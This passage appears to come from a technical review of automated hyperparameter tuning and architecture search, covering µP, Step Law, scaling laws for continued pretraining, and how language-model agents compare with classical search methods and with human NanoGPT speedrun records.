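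Some news reports made a second mistake by counting the search as part of training every model. Strubell and colleagues had listed their estimate under the heading "Training one model", which probably added to the confusion. Many models can share the result of one search. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search emitted. Their estimate implies that Meena needed a third less energy than it would have with an ordinary Transformer, but the saving they report on translation was 25%. At that rate, the reduction for Meena would have been about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

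A later search at Google produced even lower emissions. *Primer* (2021) estimates 2.06 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the search, compared with 29.26 tonnes for two large training runs in the same project. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer matched the quality of the original 2017 Transformer about 1.3 times faster, and Primer did so 4.2 times faster. If developers adopted the result widely, gains of that size would save many times the emissions of such a search. But neither design became the standard for large language models, so they were used far less than the speedups might have justified.

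### Why the largest models need another method

These searches were feasible because their trials were small. Full-size trials of a large language model are not. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, took the equivalent of 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. Three hundred such runs would take 12 years on the same GPUs. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a post about tuning such models, describes them as "too expensive to train more than once".

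Better search rules help little when tuning a large model, because any rule that learns from earlier trials needs several of them. Developers therefore tune small models and carry the settings over to the large one. They either set up the network so that the best settings stay the same as it grows, or measure how the best settings change with size and extrapolate.

### Keeping the best settings fixed with µP

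The first approach is maximal update parametrization (µP), which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues apply to tuning in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). To show why it is needed, they increased the width (the number of units per layer) of an ordinary image classifier from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold, and at the small network's best rate, the largest network trained very badly or not at all.

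The same learning rate has a stronger effect in a wider network. A unit in a hidden layer adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are random at first, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the sum grows only with √*n*. Standard initialization offsets this growth by giving the weights a variance of 1/*n*. Training updates don't cancel this way, because the optimizer moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With Adam, each weight moves by about *η* per step, so if the inputs are around 1, the sum can change by about *nη*. For *η* = 0.001, that is 0.26 at a width of 256 and 8.2 at a width of 8,192.

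The weights that turn each word into a list of numbers don't add up *n* inputs, so their updates are no stronger in a wide network. A much lower learning rate for the whole network would almost stop these weights from learning, so µP treats each kind of layer separately. The table shows how the settings for Adam change when the width doubles.

| Weights | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP |
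|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden weights | unchanged | halved | halved | halved |
| Output weights | unchanged | halved | halved | quartered |

µP makes a similar correction to attention. A Transformer compares two tokens by multiplying two lists of *d* numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, and it normally divides the sum by √*d*. That scaling is right when the lists are random, but they become correlated during training, so µP divides by *d* instead.

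With these rules, one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider. The developer sets up the large model with µP, tunes a narrow version of it and copies the settings to the full-size model.

Reusing a small model's settings on a large one works only if the best settings stop changing at a width where making the network wider would still improve its performance considerably. If both levelled off at the same width, there would be no need for the large model. Experiments show that the settings level off much earlier, but *Tensor Programs V* leaves the reason as an open theoretical question.

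### What the transfer experiments showed

Yang and Hu's team tuned small models by random search and copied the best settings to models up to 168 times larger. The translation results are median BLEU scores over repeated searches, and higher scores indicate better translation quality.

| Full-size model | Parameters in small model | Tuning cost in final runs | Result with published or default settings | Result with copied settings |
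|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | about 5 | BLEU 35.40 | BLEU 35.33 |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | about 3 | BLEU 26.40 | BLEU 26.34 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | about 1 | loss 1.731 | loss 1.683 |
| GPT-3 design, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 0.07 | loss 2.03 | loss 1.98 |

The small model can stay roughly the same size while the target grows, so tuning takes less compute relative to the final run. For BERT-large, a language model for analysing text, each trial used about 1/220 of the compute of a full run, so 256 trials used about as much as 1.2 full runs. The same trials also supplied the settings for BERT-base, a smaller version.

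On translation, the copied settings only matched the software's defaults, which people had presumably tuned heavily. They did clearly better than a random search on the full-size model with the same amount of computing. For the smaller translation model, that was enough for only five random-search trials, and the search's 25th-percentile score across 25 repeats was 33.62 BLEU, compared with 35.27 for µP. When the team copied settings without µP in the translation and BERT experiments, training diverged (the loss grew out of control).

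The GPT-3 result is the most striking but the least controlled. The team retrained the model with its original settings as a baseline, but mistakenly gave it a different way of representing word positions. The µP model also trained at 32-bit precision to avoid numerical failures, while the baseline used 16-bit. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from the copied settings.

µP doesn't carry over every setting. The best dropout and weight decay depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so someone fine-tuning on a small data set would still have to tune them. Copying settings to a deeper network worked only for one common arrangement of Transformer layers, and even then the best initial variance didn't carry over well. *Tensor Programs V* also suggests minimum sizes for the small model, such as a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps.

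*Tensor Programs V* argues that µP is the only scheme of its kind that lets settings carry over between widths. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and found that other schemes, including the standard one, could do the same with suitable learning rates for each layer. Their version of the standard scheme outperformed µP. These results weaken the case for µP in particular but support the general approach of tuning small models and adjusting each layer by a rule.

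### Predicting the best settings with fitted laws

The second approach accepts that the best settings change and fits an equation to the changes. The largest such effort is Step Law, which Houyi Li and colleagues published in 2025. They trained over 3,700 language models from scratch, covering a grid of learning rates and batch sizes at various model and data sizes. For a model with *N* parameters outside its word tables and *D* training tokens, they found

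best learning rate = 1.79 × *N*^(−0.713) × *D*^(0.307)

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × *D*^(0.571)

Doubling the model size multiplies the best learning rate by 2^(−0.713), or about 0.61. Doubling the data multiplies the best learning rate by about 1.24 and the best batch size by about 1.49.

The experiments took nearly a million GPU-hours, or over 40,000 GPU-days. That is almost twice as many GPU-days as Zoph and Le's search used, and the chips were far faster. No single training run could justify that much compute, but anyone can now use the equations for free. Human and automated work are hard to separate here, as with µP, because people chose the form of the equations and the two settings to study, and an automated sweep supplied the numbers.

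Step Law applies to training from scratch. Companies also often train a finished model further on new text, which is called continued pretraining. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to this case in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*. The main difficulty is deciding how much prior training to credit the finished model with. They solve it by measuring the model's loss on the new text and estimating how much computing a new model would need to reach the same loss.

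They begin by training models of 100 and 500 million parameters on the new text, with three batch sizes and three learning rates. From these runs they fit the loss as a function of computing *C*,

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *αC*^(−*γ*)

along with equations for the best settings at each loss. Here *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and *α* and *γ* are fitted constants. If the finished model starts at loss *L*(start), its head start is

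*C*(start) = (*α* / (*L*(start) − *L*₀))^(1/*γ*)

They add the computing planned for the new run to the head start and use the equations to find the best settings for the total. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the head start was 7 × 10^20 operations and the planned run was 2.1 × 10^21. The equations gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 768.

Zhou and colleagues report that this reduced the computing for the search by 92% compared with a grid of nine full runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. They estimated the computing for that grid but did not run it. Few developers would run such a grid, so comparing the search with a single final run is more informative. The small models took 8.15 × 10^20 operations, which is 39% of the computing for the planned final run, or 72% if a run needs only the smaller amount of computing that the 92% figure assumes.

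The predicted settings gave an average benchmark score of 51.3, but several others did almost as well. A somewhat lower learning rate scored 51.0, and batches a third or twice the predicted size scored 51.0 and 51.1. Only a learning rate ten times too high scored much lower, at 47.6. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily be noise, so the method is best seen as a way to avoid bad settings that takes little compute. An expert's guess within a factor of two or so might have done just as well.

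The success is still notable because both predictions were outside the range tried on the small models. The lowest learning rate tried was twice the predicted one, and the largest batch was a third of the predicted size. Extrapolating further is riskier. Zhou and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters and note that models of 70 billion or more might need new constants.

### When small-scale winners lose

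Both methods mainly transfer numeric settings. Choices between architectures or optimizers are harder to transfer, because one design may improve faster than another as models grow. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one changed with scale. Muon's lead over AdamW also shrank in larger models. The NASNet cell, however, transferred well from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

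The usual safeguard is to test the leading candidates at several sizes. If design A beats B by 5% at 100 million parameters, 3% at 300 million and 1% at a billion, A's lead will probably disappear in a larger model. Testing at several sizes takes far more computing than one set of small trials, but much less than a failed final run.

Numeric settings can also fail to carry over. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, a learning rate of 0.00001 was best in some smaller runs and worst in larger ones. The larger runs used different questions as well as more data, so scale may not be the only cause.

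Guo and colleagues tried to teach a language-model agent to allow for such shifts, as an experienced researcher would. They collected the results of past experiments, which took over a million GPU-hours, in a table where the agent can look up each configuration it proposes, as in NAS-Bench-101. The four kinds of task are choosing an architecture, choosing pretraining settings, tuning reinforcement learning, and mixing training data from different sources.

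The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate successful searches on experiments that needed little compute, then trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for proposing good configurations throughout a search. In the test, it saw the best configurations from the lower-compute experiments and had one to five trials on an experiment that needed more compute.

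Guo and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 for the best result any method found and 1 for the worst. The trained agent averaged 0.035, compared with 0.247 for the same model before training. Training by imitation alone gave 0.144, and reinforcement learning alone gave 0.190. The agent beat random search, older methods that learn from past tuning tasks, and larger models such as GPT-5 that had no special training. On the two tasks where they tested it, reusing the best settings from the low-compute runs did worse than the agent, so the agent had learned to do more than copy them.

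In one pretraining test, the model had 537 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Before the agent was trained, it reasoned that more data calls for a higher learning rate and chose 0.0055. After training, it also considered the model's size and chose 0.00195, which lowered the loss by 0.67%. Step Law gives about 0.0016 here. It would have been a useful baseline, because its two-line formula may already contain much of what the agent learned about this task. The formula would have had an advantage, though, since the agent's pretraining task used Step Law's own experiments, and the formula was fitted to all of them, including the test runs.

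The increase in scale from the training experiments to the test experiments was also modest. In the pretraining task, the test models were no larger than the largest models the agent had learned from, and were only trained on more data. The largest model in any task had 7 billion parameters, and the agent had learned from results at 3 billion. The agent did noticeably worse when Guo and colleagues trained it only on reinforcement-learning experiments whose best settings were the worst ones in the test, but its results recovered once the training set included examples that were less misleading.

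Like any other search, training the agent is worthwhile only if it saves more compute than it uses. Guo and colleagues estimate that after 30 tuning tasks, their approach would need 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours than starting afresh each time. They extrapolated this from a few test tasks, assuming that later ones would take the same number of GPU-hours on average.

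## Language-model agents compared with classical search

The agent that Guo and colleagues trained chose values from a fixed list of settings. A language-model agent can also edit the training code, changing things nobody thought to list. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that works this way, and it started a dispute about whether such agents do anything that older search algorithms could not.

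### Karpathy's autoresearch run

Autoresearch works on a single training script of about 630 lines. An agent repeats four steps until someone stops it.

1. The agent reads the script and the results so far, and edits the script.
2. The program trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text.
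4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

A language-model agent that repeatedly changes a single design, keeping the changes that improve its score, is in effect running an evolutionary search with a population of one, in which the model chooses each mutation. The agent can keep a change that scored better only by chance.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Karpathy left an agent running for two days on a small language model whose code he had already tuned by hand. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and the time it took to train to the level of GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Because all 700 experiments were scored on the same validation text, some changes could have seemed to help by chance, so the improvement on a larger model is good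 evidence that the gains were real.

By Karpathy's account, the agent added a multiplier to sharpen attention, which had been too diffuse in his code. It also added regularization to a set of embeddings that had none, and loosened the limits on how far back some layers could look. He said it also changed AdamW's averaging constants, the weight-decay schedule and the initial weights. Most of these changes were to numerical settings, some of which Karpathy admitted he had forgotten to tune.

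Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older name for automated model design and tuning. Some argued Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes faster if someone had first listed them as settings. Karpathy answered that his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Kahn quotes him calling early architecture search "totally useless by comparison".

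The critics' condition that someone lists the settings first is important. AdamW's constants are easy to list, but someone has to notice that a multiplier is missing before they can list it. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a public project where people compete to train a similar model quickly. Training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, and some of the gain came from new architecture code, including an extra skip connection. Bayesian optimization could not have written that code, though people had already invented the ideas in it.

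### Nine methods on the same script

Ferreira and colleagues tested the objection on the script Karpathy released. Each method had three seeds and 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and started from Karpathy's configuration, which scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

Four of the nine methods were conventional: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimization that uses many decision trees as its surrogate model. They tuned the 14 settings that a program had extracted from the script. Another four relied on a language model: an agent that could only set the same 14 values, an agent that could rewrite the whole script, and two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimization. The ninth, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

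The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. Further runs used larger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the main results; lower loss is better.

| Method | Mean loss | Standard deviation over seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
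| Code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods outperform language-model agents. Their results clearly support this for agents limited to the 14 settings, but for the code-editing agent it depends on the language model. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent took about four times as long as the classical methods to reach a similar result. With Opus 4.6, it effectively tied with TPE, finishing 0.0002 behind, far less than the spread between seeds. With a small version of Google's Gemini, the agent's code failed in 87% to 94% of trials.

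Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding out-of-memory failures, which occur when the network and its data don't fit on the GPU, mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations, but their figures only partly support this. A failed trial ended within 30 seconds, so it wasted little of the 24 hours. Random search completed about 250 valid trials per seed, compared with about 280 for TPE, yet did much worse. The agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory but did worst of all, because it hardly moved from its starting point. A low failure rate is probably more a sign that TPE and CMA-ES had learned where the good configurations were than the reason for their success.

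The experiment supports a weaker form of the critics' objection. Given a list of settings, an ordinary algorithm improved this script about as much as an agent that was free to rewrite it. But the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm would have found the changes Karpathy's agent found, because the 14 settings didn't include AdamW's averaging constants, the initial weights or the attention multiplier. The list also depended partly on Karpathy, since the extraction program collected the values he had named in capital letters.

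The setup may have understated what agents can do. They had no tools or web access and had to return each new script in a single reply. Anthropic has also since released stronger models than Opus 4.6. However, the 24 hours exclude the time the language models took to generate suggestions, which favours the agents. The study also covers only one script, and three seeds are too few to distinguish methods whose averages are this close.

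### Combining CMA-ES with a language model

The best result in the study came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration in every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model then receives the proposal, along with the centre, width and covariance matrix of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best configurations and the 20 most recent trials. It can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its sampling distribution using the result either way.

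In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and 133,143 tokens per update, with every layer attending to the full text. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and made every layer attend only to nearby text, which saves memory. It also raised one learning rate. The trial set a new best score for that run.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE is about 2.2 standard errors by a simple calculation from the table, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. Even with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, Centaur scored 0.9766, slightly better than TPE. Centaur also varied less across seeds than CMA-ES alone, whose best and worst results were far apart.

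It is less clear how the language model helped. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it chose 32% of the configurations but produced only 25% of the improvements, so its choices succeeded slightly less often than CMA-ES's. It may have helped indirectly by giving CMA-ES better results to learn from. The share of trials the language model chose also mattered. The tiny model scored 0.9744 when it chose 10% of the trials, almost as good as Opus 4.6 at 30%. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80%, it scored 0.9902, hardly better than the starting configuration. These variations had only two seeds each.

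### A default configuration mistaken for expertise

Other studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about how agents compare with classical search. The most sceptical, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026), compared an agent with several algorithms on eight tabular data sets. The task was to choose and tune one of four types of classifier, none of them a neural network.

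The agent's first configuration averaged 88.7% validation accuracy, while the first random draw averaged 83.7%. This advantage did not come from the language model's prior knowledge, because the first configuration was a fixed default, a random forest of 100 decision trees, that the program evaluated before calling the language model. Other tuning systems built on language models also start from a default.

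Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default. The agent led by 0.20 percentage points after two evaluations, had no lead after five, and was 0.37 points behind after 12. Over those 12 evaluations, the agent's own proposals raised validation accuracy 0.40 points above the default's but did not improve test accuracy.

The agent in this comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the result may not hold for larger ones. When the researchers tried seven language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 89.9% after 12 proposals, compared with about 89.5% for random search that began with the default. Nearly all the difference between models came from one data set, which involves recognising vehicle types from their outlines. On it, Haiku never got far from the default and scored 73% on the test data, while Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max scored 82%, about the same as random search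 with 40 trials. On the other seven data sets, the default was already so good that no method could improve on it much.

### Studies in which agents won

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a clear advantage for the stronger agents. Its 30 tasks were built from published research code in areas ranging from computer vision to reinforcement learning. Each method was given the result of a baseline configuration and then five trials, each with about 10% of the original training budget. A score of 0 means the final configuration did no better than the baseline, and 1 means it matched the published result.

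| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 |
| Bayesian optimization with early stopping | 0.018 |
| Random search | −0.034 |
| TPE | −0.113 |

The scoring put the conventional methods at a disadvantage because it used the result of the fifth trial rather than the best of the five. An agent can reuse its best configuration in the last trial, but random search draws its last configuration at random. Five trials are also too few for TPE, which in one widely used program draws its first ten configurations at random. The agents also received task descriptions and training logs, and some of the published code may have been in their own training data.

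The agents did learn from results, though. When Huai and colleagues hid the outcomes of the five trials from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. Even Sonnet 4.6 failed to improve on the baseline in 7 of the 30 tasks.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training language models on artificial data first, reports a fairer but much smaller comparison in its appendix. For their experiments, the researchers wrote LLMTuna, a program that prompts Sonnet 4.6 for the next configuration. LLMTuna gives the model every earlier trial, a summary of the training code and a description of each setting. LLMTuna and TPE started from the same configuration and were judged by their best trial. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 bits per byte at its tenth trial. TPE's best result in 30 trials was 0.9808, at the 22nd.

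That gap is several times the usual variation between seeds in their training runs, so noise in single trials probably doesn't explain all of it. But Stern and colleagues compared the two methods on only one configuration of their experiment, and repeating the searches could change the outcome. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, CMA-ES's best and worst seeds differed by three times as much.

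### Tuning the speed of training

The largest advantage for an agent came on a different kind of problem, speeding up the training of large language models. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tuned settings such as how to divide a model among GPUs, which intermediate results to store or recompute, and which software moves data between machines. These settings should not affect what the model learns, and a separate program rejects changes known to affect it.

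Each method had the same limit on GPU-hours and ran three searches for each of two large open models, starting from public configurations. The table shows the average gain in tokens processed per second.

| Method | MiniMax-M2 on 64 GPUs | GLM-4.5 on 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 34% |
| TPE, skipping trials likely to run out of memory | 56% | 4% |
| TPE | 47% | 2% |
| Random search | 33% | 8% |
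| OptiCo, an earlier agent limited to 11 settings | 22% | 0% |

ATTUNE also used less than half as many GPU-hours as TPE. With plain TPE and random search, between 39% and 67% of trials failed. The agent's lead on GLM-4.5 can't be due to its larger search space, because TPE and random search could also choose every setting used in its best configurations.

In one search, the agent stopped splitting individual layers across GPUs, and the model ran out of memory. The agent traced the problem to stored intermediate results and switched to recomputing them, reasoning that this would take little extra time because the GPUs were often idle. The final configuration was 55% faster than the public one. In the other two searches on this model, the agent gave up on the same idea when the model ran out of memory, and the final configurations were only 22% and 25% faster.

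Part of ATTUNE's success comes from written instructions that include lessons from earlier tuning. Without them, its average gain fell from 88% to 67% on one smaller model and from 49% to 43% on another. Removing the logs also lowered the averages, but the drop was not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues later checked the lessons against their records and found that about a fifth were wrong.

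The paper also reports that on three models Amazon trains for its own use, ATTUNE's configurations were on average 1.7 times as fast as those of the team's experts. But the researchers had developed ATTUNE on these same models, and they don't report how long the experts spent tuning. Gains were much smaller over configurations that hardware vendors had tuned for the same type of GPU. ATTUNE sped up one of these, for a 405-billion-parameter model, by 7% and couldn't improve another.

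### Why the results differ

These studies gave the two sides different numbers of trials and different kinds of help.

| Study | Trials per search | What the agent had that the algorithms lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | about 300 or more | knowledge of the task, and in some runs freedom to edit code | agents tied at best |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 12 for the agent, 40 for the algorithms | a good default, until the researchers shared it | small agent fell behind |
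| Huai and colleagues | 5 | task descriptions and logs | stronger agents won |
| Stern and colleagues | up to 30 | a summary of the code | agent won its one test |
| Fan and colleagues | about 8 to 38 | logs, source code and earlier lessons | agent won |

Whether agents outperform classical search depends largely on the number of trials. TPE and CMA-ES start without any information about neural networks and rely entirely on trial scores, so they need dozens of trials to find good values, while a language model can generate sensible ones from the start. Agents therefore tend to do better in searches of five to 30 trials but lose that advantage in searches of several hundred. Short searches are often the only practical option for large models, so the early advantage can be useful.

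A language model's early suggestions help little when the default is already nearly optimal, as on most of the tabular data sets. They help more when the default was written for another purpose, as with MiniMax-M2's public configuration, which was meant for reinforcement learning on twice as many GPUs.

The effect of the search space is less consistent. Fan and colleagues limited their agent to OptiCo's 11 settings and tested it on two models. The limited agent fell far behind the unrestricted one on one model, because the most valuable change wasn't among those settings, but did about as well on the other, where the best changes were. Freedom to edit anything therefore helps when the people who chose the settings left out something important, which is hard to know in advance.

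### Agents that design architectures

Karpathy's agent mostly adjusted an existing network. In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues had presented a more ambitious system, ASI-Arch, in which agents propose, program and test new architectures. They called it an "AlphaGo moment" for architecture discovery. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 linear-attention designs that its developers described as state of the art.

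Critics thought the title greatly overstated the results. The agents had explored designs on very small models, and the improvements over human designs were modest. The developers compared their designs with a few human ones, which can't show whether an equally long random or evolutionary search would have done as well. Picking 106 winners from so many short experiments also tends to favour designs that scored well by chance.

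*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with conventional search. Sonnet 4.6 first designs and tests up to 160 networks for a task. It then turns the best one into a search space by marking parts of the network as slots and writing several alternatives for each. Finally, an evolutionary algorithm tests up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

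The system beat the best published result on 11 of 17 varied tasks, including classifying images projected onto a sphere and identifying who wrote a text. The language model's own design already beat the published results on 10. Other teams had trained the published networks with different recipes, so Jeong and colleagues retrained their own final networks on six tasks with the main rival method's recipe. The retrained networks still won on four.

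On those six tasks, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with ten seeds. The evolutionary stage significantly improved the language model's design on three, for example reducing the average error on the spherical images from 47.4% to 45.2%. On the other three, average test results got slightly worse. The evolutionary stage used 160 extra trials, so this comparison doesn't show that evolution is better than asking the language model for more designs. In a separate experiment with equal total trials, the language model's designs improved quickly and then levelled off, and switching to evolution at that point gave better results on several tasks, though not all.

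The search space that the language model wrote mattered more than the algorithm used to search it. Random search did as well as evolution in this space, with each winning on three of the six tasks. On a puzzle made of tiled photographs, 160 random trials in the new space gave an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 random trials in the rival method's space gave 69.1%. Earlier architecture searches relied on people to supply a good space, but here a language model wrote it. Weaker models sometimes failed to write a good one. Qwen3.6-35B wrote some defective alternatives, and the evolutionary stage made its result worse on five of the six tasks.

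### Separating architecture from tuning

Jeong and colleagues also checked whether their gains came from better training settings. They kept the language model's first network and let the model tune only the training recipe for 160 trials. On the tiled photographs, this reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while searching over architecture and recipe together reduced it to 11.2%. On five of the six tasks, the architecture mattered much more than the recipe, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because the first network for the tiled photographs was little better than guessing among four classes, while almost every network in the CIFAR-10 spaces was already good.

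Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, addressed the same question with Karpathy's loop. An agent based on GPT-5.4 improved small transformers with 8.6 million parameters in five-minute trials. In some runs it could change anything, and in others only training settings such as learning rates. Further runs used randomly chosen architectures with the default settings. The study included 3,106 experiments on English text, proteins, and SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a short string of characters.

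| Data | Unchanged script | Agent, training settings only | Agent, free to change anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| SMILES | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

The figures are average validation losses in bits per byte. On English, tuning alone accounted for 19% of the improvement and freedom to change the architecture for the other 81%. On SMILES, the agent that could only tune did better than the unrestricted one, but the difference in final loss was not statistically significant, although Wijaya calls architecture search counterproductive there. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.001, but the detailed results show that this value is for the comparison between tuning and the unchanged script. There is better evidence that restricting the agent made the search on SMILES faster. On proteins, no difference between the methods was significant.

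Even on English, the result doesn't show that the agent's judgement caused the improvement. Over the whole search, the agent's lead over randomly drawn architectures was not statistically significant, with only three to five runs per method. Several of its most useful changes were also already well known, such as letting groups of attention heads share data.

To test the five-minute trial, Wijaya also trained 20 random architectures on SMILES for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the results was 0.54, so the short trial identified large differences but often put similar architectures in the wrong order. Other searches that use five-minute trials could have the same problem, including Karpathy's, although his changes did carry over to a larger model.

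*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* studies a much longer search, in which agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy, which the paper presents as evidence that the agents were searching over architectures and not just tuning hyperparameters.

Architecture here mostly means which of six pretrained networks processed the video frames. All of the 100 best configurations used V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, and 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, which was trained on still images. The agents found the right network by choosing from this existing set. The 94% figure also depends on how many poor networks they tried, so it doesn't measure how much they gained by changing the architecture.

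The comparison with classical search is weak too. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for a new random search. But those 50 experiments came after the last of several bug fixes, when the agents had already run more than 7,000 experiments and could use what they had learned. TPE scored 0.987 after 50 experiments, but it could choose only among configurations that the agents had already produced. The agents also had help from a conventional method. They wrote three to five configurations at a time, and an automatic sweep over learning rates and other settings expanded these to about 25. The second-best configuration listed in the paper came from that sweep.

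## Language-model agents compared with human record-holders

Agents have also tried to beat records that many people had spent months improving, which is a harder test than beating one person's configuration. The main contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, for which Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon.

Entrants train a small language model until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27. On the main track, they try to do this in the least wall-clock time on eight H100 GPUs, and they may change almost anything except the data. A newer track counts training steps instead of time, so an optimizer that takes fewer but slower steps can win. Its rules fix the data and the architecture, a model with 124 million parameters, so entrants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some related settings such as weight decay.

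### Two years of human records

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the wall-clock track in April 2026. Over nearly two years, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Most of the speedup came from fairly simple changes. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate multiplied the speed by about 21, and deeper ideas such as Muon account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contributor made training 30% faster essentially by adopting a newly released attention library. Ideas taken directly from papers or software multiplied the speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and inventions by 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

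The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with help from Claude Code, and the public history omits failed attempts. Still, the ratings suggest that agents that mostly combine known ideas are working as people did for much of this contest.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human partner. METR rated none of the agents' ideas as deep, but four records are too few to show that agents differ from recent human entrants. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

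Both people and agents have since improved the time. In May, three Yale students cut it by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). In June, Recursive announced a new best result from its automated research system (*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, 2026). Wang (2026) gives the improvement as 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or 3%.

### Agents with access to human work

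Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, ran a larger experiment on the step-counting track and reported it in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For two weeks, two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked on the company's idle machines. They ran about 10,000 trials, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

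Claude beat the human record by 2%. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), one of the company's engineers, says a training run takes 15 to 20 minutes. If each run used eight GPUs, the search used as much compute as 5,000 to 7,000 complete runs, and a 2% saving per run would take more than 250,000 runs to recover it. For a model this small, the search is worthwhile only if the methods carry over to larger models.

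The main objection is that the agents recombined public human work. They could read other entrants' submissions, and by the last round people had overtaken the agents. Bakouch says the team then gave the agents the human records from the previous few weeks and told them to improve on them. Claude's final recipe relied on Contra-Muon, another entrant's variant of Muon, and used Soap for some of the weights. Claude found Contra-Muon only after a person restarted it and it looked at the public submissions again.

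A separate round tested the agents' own ideas by requiring every proposal to pass a novelty check. Neither agent improved on the baseline.

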